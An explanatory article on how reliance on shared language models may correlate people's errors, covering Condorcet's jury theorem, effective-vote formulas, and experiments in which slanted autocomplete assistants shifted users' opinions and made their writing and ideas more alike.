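# Language model assistance and the correlation of human opinions and errors

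## What are correlated opinions and errors, and why do they matter to a majority?

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. People use these programs to draft letters, check facts, evaluate arguments or decide what to do. When many people rely on the same model, or on similar ones, their opinions and mistakes may stop being independent. Two people's errors are independent if, once we know the right answer and how hard the question is, learning that one person got it wrong doesn't help us predict whether the other did. Errors are correlated if people get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent.

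Correlated errors are an old problem in voting theory, where they determine how far people should trust a majority. If a hundred people go wrong for unrelated reasons, most of their mistakes cancel out in the count, but if they all go wrong for the same reason, counting votes doesn't help. The same reasoning applies when a patient seeks a second opinion or a user asks several language models the same question.

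### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made a mathematical case for majority voting in 1785. In his theorem, a group votes between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that every voter picks the correct alternative with the same probability p, which is above one half, and independence, meaning roughly that the voters' errors are unrelated. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and it approaches certainty.

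For n independent voters, Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give that probability as a sum of binomial terms:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. Take 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. On average 60.6 of them vote correctly, and the standard deviation of that count is about 4.9. The majority fails only if the count drops to 50 or below, about two standard deviations under the average, and the sum comes to roughly 98%. So a crowd of people who are each wrong four times in ten is wrong, as a crowd, about one time in fifty.

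Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that shows why adding voters can make a majority more accurate. Two voters added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote. Either the correct side leads by one and both new voters are wrong, or it trails by one and both are right. If p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half, the second case is more likely than the first, so each added pair makes a correct majority slightly more likely. If p is below one half, each added pair makes a correct majority less likely, and 101 independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce one only about 2% of the time.

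Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, point out that under the theorem's assumptions, if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority has well under a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing wrongly. This is implausible for real electorates, and Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the independence condition.

### What independence has to mean

Condorcet's theorem assumes that votes are independent once the truth is fixed, so votes can still be correlated overall. Suppose two competent jurors hear the same trial. If the first votes "guilty", the defendant probably is guilty, so the second will probably vote "guilty" too. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) uses this case to show that accurate opinions correlate through the truth. Under the theorem's assumption, if we already know that the defendant is guilty, the first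 juror's vote does not help us predict the second's.

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still correlate through common causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Voters hear the same witnesses, learned the same methods and sit in the same hot room. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The economists all read the same published evidence about the banks, so if the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will make the same mistake.

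Both papers address this by holding fixed the whole decision problem, meaning the truth plus every cause that two or more voters share. We can then reasonably treat the votes as independent again. But the competence condition can now fail, because on some problems the shared evidence is misleading and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

In one of their examples, half of the problems are easy, and each voter is right on them 99% of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter is right on them 49% of the time. A single voter is therefore right 74% of the time overall. A large group is almost always right on the easy problems, but on the difficult ones its majority is increasingly likely to be wrong as the group grows. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right on about 51% of all problems, and the limit is 50%, so the government would do better to ask one economist.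 In general, the accuracy of a very large group settles at the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share on which each voter is right half the time. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% are difficult, the group's error rate settles at 20%, its shared-error floor, as more people join.

The same example shows why researchers need to account for problem difficulty before attributing correlated errors to a shared adviser, such as a language model. Each voter errs on 26% of problems. If errors fell at random, two voters would both err on 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7%, of them. In fact they both err on 13%, because nearly all the errors fall in the difficult half. Their errors therefore have a correlation of about 0.32, even though the voters have never met and take no advice.

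The source of the correlation hardly matters to the majority itself, because coinciding errors fail to cancel whether they arise from a hard question or from everyone asking the same adviser. Difficulty matters when a researcher wants to know what caused the errors to coincide. But a researcher who also held fixed the adviser's actual answer, along with every other common cause, could find that people's remaining errors were independent, and would have removed the effect being studied. The useful comparison holds the truth and the difficulty fixed and lets the adviser's influence vary.

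### How much correlation costs

Statisticians have long had a way to express the loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For votes, the usual estimate of that smaller number is

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

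where k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between the errors of two of them. The formula comes from comparing variances. The share of correct votes among k independent voters has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. If every pair has correlation r, the variance grows by the factor 1 + (k − 1)r, and the effective number is the size of the independent group that would have the same variance. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula, which carries the name of the survey statistician Leslie Kish, to a panel of language models, that is, to several models that answer the same question.

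For nine voters it gives:

| Average error correlation | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.4 | about 2.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which looks negligible on a scatter plot, reduces nine votes to the equivalent of five independent ones. Adding voters helps only up to a point, because the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. That limit is ten votes at a correlation of 0.1 and two and a half at 0.4, even for a panel of thousands.

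Krishna Ladha asked in 1992 how much of Condorcet's theorem survives when votes correlate. His result, as Arrhenius and Markström state it, is a guaranteed minimum:

probability of a correct majority ≥ d² / (d² + σ²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the group size, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, which includes the covariance of every pair of votes. Positive correlation raises σ² and weakens the guarantee, while negative correlation lowers σ² and strengthens it, because one voter's mistake then tends to coincide with another's correct vote.

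If the 101 voters from before are independent, Ladha's formula guarantees that the majority is right at least 81% of the time. (The true figure is 98%.) With an average correlation of 0.1, the guarantee falls to 28%, which is useless because any one of the voters is right 60% of the time. The average correlation has to stay below about 0.02 for the formula to guarantee that this majority does at least as well as one of its members. A majority can do well at higher correlations, but guaranteeing that requires knowing more than the average correlation.

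*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites Marcus Pivato's 2017 result that a growing electorate can still find the truth, even when voters influence one another, if the average covariance between them shrinks as the group expands. This can happen when people mostly influence their neighbours, but a source that reaches everyone is a different case. Voting theorists model such a source as an "opinion leader" whom others tend to follow, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into ordinary covariances and correlations.

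### Why the average correlation is not enough

The effective number of votes is a useful summary of how much the share of correct votes fluctuates, but it does not determine how often the majority is right. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives an example with three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, where every pair has a correlation of 0.2. He computed the lowest and highest majority accuracy that these figures allow. The table compares both with the majority accuracy of three independent jurors of the same ability.

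| Outcome | Correlation 0.2, lowest | Correlation 0.2, highest | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55% | 45% | 42% |
| Exactly two right | 15% | 45% | 42% |
| Exactly one right | 30% | 0% | 14% |
| None right | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| Majority right | 70% | 90% | 84% |

The two correlated juries have the same individual accuracy and the same pairwise correlation, so the formula assigns each of them about 2.1 effective votes. But one jury is less accurate than a single juror and the other is more accurate than three independent jurors, because their errors are grouped differently. Two mistakes are enough to make the verdict wrong, so the worst jury is the one whose mistakes come in pairs. In the best jury, either one juror is wrong and is outvoted, or all three are wrong at once and the third mistake does not change the verdict.

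Real juries presumably lie somewhere between these extremes. If the votes are linked only in pairs, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Under another assumption in the same paper, that voting is as close to independent as possible, correlation makes no difference to the majority's accuracy. The pairwise average leaves out how often three, five or all nine members of a panel fail on the same question, so it is worth counting those shared failures directly.

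### Three meanings of "more alike"

People who worry that language models make everyone think alike may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Suppose a hundred people rate a proposed tax on a scale from 1 to 7. If an assistant nudges every rating up by a point, the average rises but the differences between people stay the same. Experimenters detect this shared shift of opinion by comparing people who used an assistant with a similar group who did not. If instead the people at 1 and 2 move up while those at 6 and 7 move down, the spread narrows and the average may not change. Researchers call such a loss of variety in texts and ideas homogenization.

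Neither change involves error, at least if nobody claims that the tax has a correct rating. Correlated errors can be detected only over many questions with known answers. If two people each miss 20 out of 100 equally hard questions and their errors are independent, they will both miss about 4 of the same questions. If they both miss 15 of the same questions, their errors are strongly correlated, although each person's score is still 80.

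The three can occur together or separately. Opinions may become more alike because everyone has moved closer to the truth, which makes them more accurate but less varied. A shift on one question may be a correction. But if one source shifts everyone's opinions on many questions, rightly on most and wrongly on some, their errors will coincide on the questions where it misled them. An experiment that finds a shift on a single topic shows one way errors could become correlated, but it doesn't measure the correlation.

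Plain agreement is also a poor measure, as the two jurors illustrate. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, while two who are each right 60% of the time will agree on 52%, so high agreement may only mean that both judges are good. The share of one judge's errors that the other also makes is more informative. If the two 90% judges are independent and the questions are equally hard, that share should be one in ten.

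When a question has more than two possible answers, one can also check how often two judges who are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. If there are four options and each judge picks at random among the three wrong ones, they would match a third of the time. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unconnected judges should match somewhat more often than that.

Language models could cause people's errors to coincide in two ways. Many people may use the same model and trust it when it makes a mistake. Or people may use models from different companies that fail on the same questions. Experiments on people who work with an assistant provide evidence about the first possibility, and comparisons of the models' own answers provide evidence about the second. To infer errors in a population from similarity between models, researchers also need to know how often people accept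 a model's answer when it is wrong.

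## Do opinionated writing assistants change what people think?

Many email programs and word processors now suggest the next few words as a person types. A tool whose suggestions favour one side of a question is called an opinionated assistant. It can easily change what people write, since accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke. But its users' opinions become less independent only if it also changes what they think after they stop writing. Two large studies, published in 2023 and 2026, have tested this, and both found an opinion shift, meaning that people who wrote with the assistant afterwards reported views closer to its side than people who wrote alone did.

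### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a paid-study website, showed them a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society, and required them to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote alone, 508 wrote with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 wrote with one that opposed it.

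Both assistants ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Whenever a participant paused, a suggested continuation appeared in grey about a second and a half later. The participant could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or keep typing. To slant the suggestions, the researchers first added a hidden line before the participant's text that instructed the model to explain why social media is good (or bad). But when a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model's continuations took the participant's side, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Raters later judged that 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the participant had begun.

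The assistants' slant carried over into the posts. Independent judges found that 28% of the control group's sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, a little less than "twice as likely" suggests.

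Participants then filled in a survey that asked, among other things, whether social media is good for society overall. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect size d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. These effects are small by convention, but both are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p < 0.005). The two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, so the cause can't simply be that using any assistant makes people fonder of technology.

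Convenience seems to account for only part of the effect on what people wrote. The effect was larger among those who finished quickly, some of whom may have pressed the tab key just to get paid sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38, while the posts of people who took four to six minutes differed by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting anything from the model. Another 25% were part theirs and part the model's, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

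Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views the assistant supported disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted. Most participants also denied that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence latent persuasion. A model that produces some views more readily than others makes those views easier to express, and its users drift towards them. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which somebody composes a message to win people over, latent persuasion can happen without anyone intending it, because the slant may be an accident of how a company trained the model.

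The researchers asked participants only at the end of the study what they had thought before it began, because they worried that people who stated a view beforehand would feel committed to it. The assistant had affected these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. This doesn't undermine the main result, because random assignment should have made the groups' starting opinions similar. But the comparison between people who initially agreed and disagreed with the assistant, including how many of each noticed its slant, is less reliable because it depends on those recollections.

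### More topics, and opinions measured in advance

Most of the same team returned to the question in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total, and preregistered both by recording their plans before collecting the data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes how the experiments were set up and includes an interview with the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci.

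In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, while others received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A third group read the model's arguments as a list and then wrote without help. On a scale from 1 to 5, the people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect.

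In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. Recording opinions beforehand avoided the 2023 study's reliance on memory. The results also show that the effect isn't limited to social media, a topic Jakesch and colleagues had picked partly because few people hold entrenched views on it.

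The suggestions openly took a side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Even so, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

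The half-point shift is probably larger than the 2023 effect. Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation between 1 and 1.4 when people disagree. If that holds here, the shift is between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 in 2023.

Roughly 30% of participants accepted none of the assistant's words, yet their attitudes also shifted, according to Dolan. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also reports a shift among people who used none of the suggested text. Neither article gives the size of this shift. In the interview, Williams-Ceci says attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could describe an average over everyone who saw suggestions, though she adds that mere exposure may be enough to change attitudes.

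If people who accept none of the assistant's suggestions did shift, a simple comparison with the control group would probably understate the shift. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accept none probably start out further from its view than the average person. They would have to move toward that view just to match the control group.

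### Warnings did not help

In the experiment with four topics, the researchers told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' opinions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the early warning to work, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

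With 1,097 people spread over four topics and several groups, the test could easily have missed a small benefit, such as a warning that reduced the shift by a fifth. But the result does count against the idea that a brief warning would solve the problem.

A British study of ordinary assistants had a similar result. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 669 people write political paragraphs and then let them edit versions that a language model had written for them. Some participants had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends, for example, to make a writer's political opinion seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text (about 23% of the time without a notice) or on how often they preferred it to their own (about 58%). The study did not measure whether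 people's opinions changed.

Warnings may work better in open debate. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the party they opposed, and this warning made the model less persuasive.

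That warning had two advantages over the ones in the autocomplete experiment. It tied the bias to a political opponent, which gives people a motive to resist, and the participants were in an argument, where they could recognize each claim and answer it. Someone who knows that an autocomplete tool is slanted will still see a finished sentence at the cursor whenever they stop to think. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear alongside the suggestions, but these experiments did not test this.

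### Why would a suggestion change a writer's mind?

The simplest explanation is that people learned something: a suggestion may mention a benefit or harm that the writer had never considered, and the writer may reasonably change their mind. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas people responding to arguments should drift as the arguments accumulate. I put more weight on the 2026 comparison with the plain list. If the arguments alone caused the effect, reading them as a list should have had as much effect as seeing them in autocomplete, but it had less.

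But the list and the autocomplete tool differ in more than one way. People can skim a list before they start writing, while the tool's suggestions appear at every pause, so the autocomplete group may have paid more attention to the arguments.

Another possibility is deference. In the 2023 study, 84% of the people whose side the assistant supported said it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it wasn't. People who think a source is an expert may adopt its opinion without weighing its reasons. The failed warnings count against this explanation, because learning that an adviser is biased ought to make people defer to it less. (Unless they didn't believe the warning.)

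People may also work out what they think from what they have written. According to self-perception theory, someone without a firm view of fracking who has just typed three sentences against it may conclude that they oppose it. Cognitive dissonance theory similarly holds that people are uncomfortable when their words and beliefs conflict, and adjust their beliefs to match. Consistent with both theories, Jakesch and colleagues found a strong influence on people who often accepted suggestions. But this is weak evidence, because those people were also more likely to have already agreed with the assistant. Neither theory explains why people who accepted no suggestions would change their opinions, unless the suggestions also changed what they wrote in their own words.

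Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at that possibility. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session, pausing wherever a suggestion had appeared. Several described being interrupted while they were still working out what to say. They stopped searching their memory, read the suggestion and asked themselves whether they agreed with it. If they broadly did, they often accepted it and added examples from their own lives. One participant had planned to write mostly about the positives of social media but ended up accepting criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another rejected a suggestion but then wrote about the same topic to argue against it. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything they didn't like, though they had less control over which ideas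 the assistant showed them.

The same paper reanalyses 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, so it provides no new test of opinion shift. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and contact with friends. When a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were 3.97 times as high. For the words that participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

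Some of this association probably runs in the opposite direction, because the model continues whatever the writer has typed. Someone who begins a sentence about addiction will tend to get suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical assistant did devote more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did. But those posts include text they accepted from the model, so the evidence that suggestions steer what people write themselves is tentative.

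The timings are consistent with the interviews. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers calculated that this would have been only 72 seconds if people had paused as the control group did. So people with an assistant seem to have spent about 40 extra seconds, perhaps more, reading and judging its suggestions.

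These findings make another explanation plausible, which psychologists call biased scanning. When someone asks for your opinion, you answer from the considerations that come to mind, and if you have just been reading reasons on one side, those come to mind first. This could explain why people shift without accepting any suggested text, why they don't notice, and why warnings fail, since knowing that you have read only one side doesn't tell you the other side's reasons. I think it fits best of the four explanations, but it is still a conjecture. Williams-Ceci mentions it to Dolan alongside self-perception and dissonance, and says that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

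### Would ordinary assistants have the same effect?

In both studies the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to see what such a tool could do, and that most commercial tools would be less consistent. Without an extra hidden instruction, GPT-3 tended to go along with whatever the writer was already arguing, which supports their claim about commercial tools. But their participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while people use commercial tools day after day. It's hard to say which difference matters more.

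Röttger and colleagues tested how assistants change political writing when nobody tells them to take a side. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, drawn from a pool of 100. They wrote a paragraph on each, and then Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph. Writers were asked to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know about the AI judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100.

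Röttger and colleagues did not ask whether the writers themselves became more extreme. If people do infer their opinions from text they have approved, paragraphs that overstate their views might gradually make those views more extreme. Supporters and opponents of a proposal would then move further apart, but the average opinion might not change. An experiment that compares averages, like the 2023 one, could miss this.

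The assistant's influence also extends to people who never used it. In a follow-up with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions slightly further than the human ones, by 1.41 points on a 100-point scale.

Paid participants writing for a researcher also have little to lose if the text doesn't quite say what they mean. People writing to their employer, or in public under their own name, would presumably check more carefully. The main studies of opinion shift are not independent of each other. The 2026 experiments have six authors, four of whom worked on the 2023 experiment, so a replication by an unrelated team would be stronger evidence than another by the same group.

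### What a small shift does to a divided public

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is too small for most individuals to notice, but it can matter in a vote. Suppose that opinions on a proposal follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that everyone above a certain point votes yes. If the public is evenly split, that point is the average. If everyone's opinion then shifts 0.2 standard deviations towards yes, the point is 0.2 standard deviations below the new average, and about 58% of people are above it and vote yes, instead of 50%.

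The 2023 survey allows a rough check of this reasoning. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society. A shift of 0.22 standard deviations should raise that to about 43%, and the actual figure was 45%.

Only people near the dividing point change sides, so the shift matters less when the public is already lopsided. If 90% support a proposal, the same push raises support to only 93%. The shift also matters less when fewer people use the assistant. If a quarter of an evenly split public uses it, the result is 52 to 48. Assistants with opposite slants would largely cancel each other out, so the overall effect depends heavily on whether the models that companies deploy lean the same way.

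One widely used assistant could also make votes less independent without favouring either side overall. If everyone used it, and it pushed opinion by 0.2 standard deviations towards yes on half of all questions and towards no on the rest, questions that would otherwise split evenly would get either 58% or 42% yes votes. Any two people's votes would then have a correlation of about 0.025. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the share voting yes, even in an electorate of millions, would vary from question to question about as much as it would among 40 independent voters.

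This is an inference from the experiments, and nobody has measured it in a real population. It assumes that everyone uses the same assistant and that the shift in opinion lasts until the vote.

### How long does the shift last?

That last assumption is the most doubtful. Participants in both studies reported their opinions in the same session as the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues, discussing the ethics of the 2023 experiment, call the shift "likely transient" and compare it to the effect of ordinary advertising. Dolan reports that it is unclear whether the 2026 shift lasts for weeks or months, or whether repeated use would compound it.

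If the shift happens only because one side's reasons are fresh in people's minds, it should fade as they think about other things, perhaps within hours. If people have learned new arguments, or have come to see themselves as opponents of fracking, it could last much longer. Following up with them a few weeks later would therefore help explain the shift and show how much it matters.

The closest evidence on whether changes of opinion last comes from conversations with a chatbot. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Sheen (2025) had Americans discuss legal markets in kidneys with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued in favour of such markets. The chatbot used one of four kinds of argument: an appeal to overall welfare, moral duty or emotion, or a story. A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their view. All four kinds of argument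 shifted opinion immediately, and most of the change remained after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had a detectable effect, but when Sheen combined the groups, there was still a change at eighteen weeks.

By then only 350 of the original 632 participants remained. Even at seven weeks, the 449 people left were split into five groups of about 90, a small number for detecting a modest difference, so the other arguments may still have had an effect that the study missed. Sheen's result shows that a conversation of about four minutes with a language model can still have some effect on people's views months later. But those participants were openly debating a proposal that many had probably never thought much about, and the chatbot answered their objections directly. Autocomplete suggestions offer no such exchange, so their effect may well fade sooner.

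## Does writing with a language model make people's texts and ideas more alike?

An assistant can make people's writing more alike even if it favours neither side of a question. Suppose ten people want to write to their council in defence of a local library, and each would have given a different reason. If the same program suggests the children's reading hour to all of them and most accept, the council still gets ten letters in favour, but with fewer reasons among them. Each letter may well be better than the one its author would have written alone. Researchers can't detect this loss of variety from a single letter, so they have to compare many texts.

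### How researchers compare texts

The simplest way to measure how alike texts are is to count shared phrases. Researchers list every distinct four-word sequence in a set of texts and calculate what share of them appear in at least two texts. Anyone can check this count, but it misses cases where two writers make the same point in different words. The share also rises with the number and length of the texts, even if the writing is no more alike, so a fair comparison has to hold both fixed.

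Vocabulary counts measure how many different words a writer uses within one text, not how similar texts are to one another. A hundred essays could each have a rich vocabulary and still be nearly identical.

Researchers use text embeddings to detect similar meanings expressed in different words. A program called an encoder turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine over all pairs of texts measures how similar a group's texts are overall.

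People can also read the ideas and count the distinct ones. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* does this with data from an experiment by Oliva and Storm, in which people listed up to five uses for an item, some with Google and some without. About 81% of the lists reached the maximum of five, so individuals in the two conditions could hardly differ in how many uses they produced. The reanalysis drew 10,000 simulated groups at each size it tested, from 1 to 40 people, and counted the distinct uses in each group. As group size increased, the groups without Google came to have more distinct uses than those with it, in all 20 combinations of five human coders and four items. Google's search engine is not a language model, but the result shows how a shared source can leave a group with fewer distinct ideas even when each person lists just as many.

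### Essays and stories

In an early controlled experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote opinion essays of about 300 words on ten questions, such as which things students learn at school are most important. They wrote alone, with suggestions from GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The writing platform recorded every keystroke, so the researchers could separate the text people typed from the text the model supplied.

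Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar across authors and less varied in vocabulary and content. GPT-3 had no detectable effect. Both models are now outdated, but most later assistants, like InstructGPT, were trained in some form on human feedback, and Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, cite other evidence that such training reduces variety of style.

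The loss of variety came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, and the sentences people typed themselves stayed as varied as before. This finding is in tension with the reanalysis of the 2023 social media experiment, in which suggestions seemed to influence which topics people raised in their own words. But those suggestions favored one side of a single question, which may have steered writers more than ordinary suggestions do.

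*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a similar effect in short stories. Some of the writers in the study had access to story ideas from a language model. Readers judged their stories to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more like one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model while the public gets a narrower range of stories.

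The estimate of the effect's size comes from the 293 stories that Liu and Shu (2026) later re-examined in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Stories by writers who saw one AI idea were, on average, 0.56 standard deviations more similar to the others in their group than stories by people who wrote alone were to theirs. If similarity follows a bell curve, the typical AI-assisted story was more similar to its group than about 71% of unassisted stories were to theirs.

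In a more recent experiment, Li, Hu and colleagues (*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026) passed stories through a chain of six stages, from a plan through a draft to two rounds of review and revision. Each chain used either six different people or six separate runs of GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by then. Raters gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, against 4.35 for the human ones. But the AI stories were less diverse, scoring 0.19 against 0.53 on a measure defined as one minus average similarity. Two AI stories that started from the same prompt shared a plot as well as a style. In both, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

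The all-AI chains had no person to reject a plot or add a memory, so they show how far convergence might go if people left all the writing to AI. People also converge without AI. Diversity in the human chains fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the second revision.

### Brainstorming

Convergence of ideas is easier to see in brainstorming, because people write their ideas down directly. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT with another creativity aid in a study of 36 people. People using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, attribute the similarity to the model proposing similar ideas to different users.

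Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found less variety among the ideas of ChatGPT users in 37 of 45 comparisons. In one task, people had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan. Nine people who worked separately with ChatGPT chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", which shows that their ideas were not independent.

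### Indian and American writers

If an assistant draws everyone towards the same style, some people's writing will change more than others'. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss to ask for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each country wrote unaided, and the others received autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

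With suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. This was true of what they wrote about, including which foods they chose, and how they described things. Some described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions also sped up the Americans' writing more than the Indians'.

The four groups had between 24 and 36 people each, so the experiment can't give a precise estimate of the effect. It also doesn't show that every non-Western group would respond the same way. It is particularly useful because it shows whose writing moved toward whose, while an average similarity score shows only that the texts became more alike.

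### Does it depend on what people ask for?

In the largest of the studies of student writing, Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite each of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College three times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt asked the model to improve the essay, another to strengthen the argument with counterarguments, rebuttals and better links between paragraphs, and the third to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then graded all the versions on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the standard deviation of the grades, so a lower number means the essays received more similar grades.

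| What GPT-5 graded | Original essays | "Improve" | Stronger argument | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between and within paragraphs | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Originality of structure | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Depth of argument | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Range of perspectives | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The grades for links between paragraphs converged most. Before rewriting, the weakest third of the essays averaged 2.09 and the strongest third 3.49. After the plain request for improvement, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12. Depth of argument became more uniform under the two open-ended prompts, but more varied when the prompt asked for a stronger argument. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not intrinsic to it.

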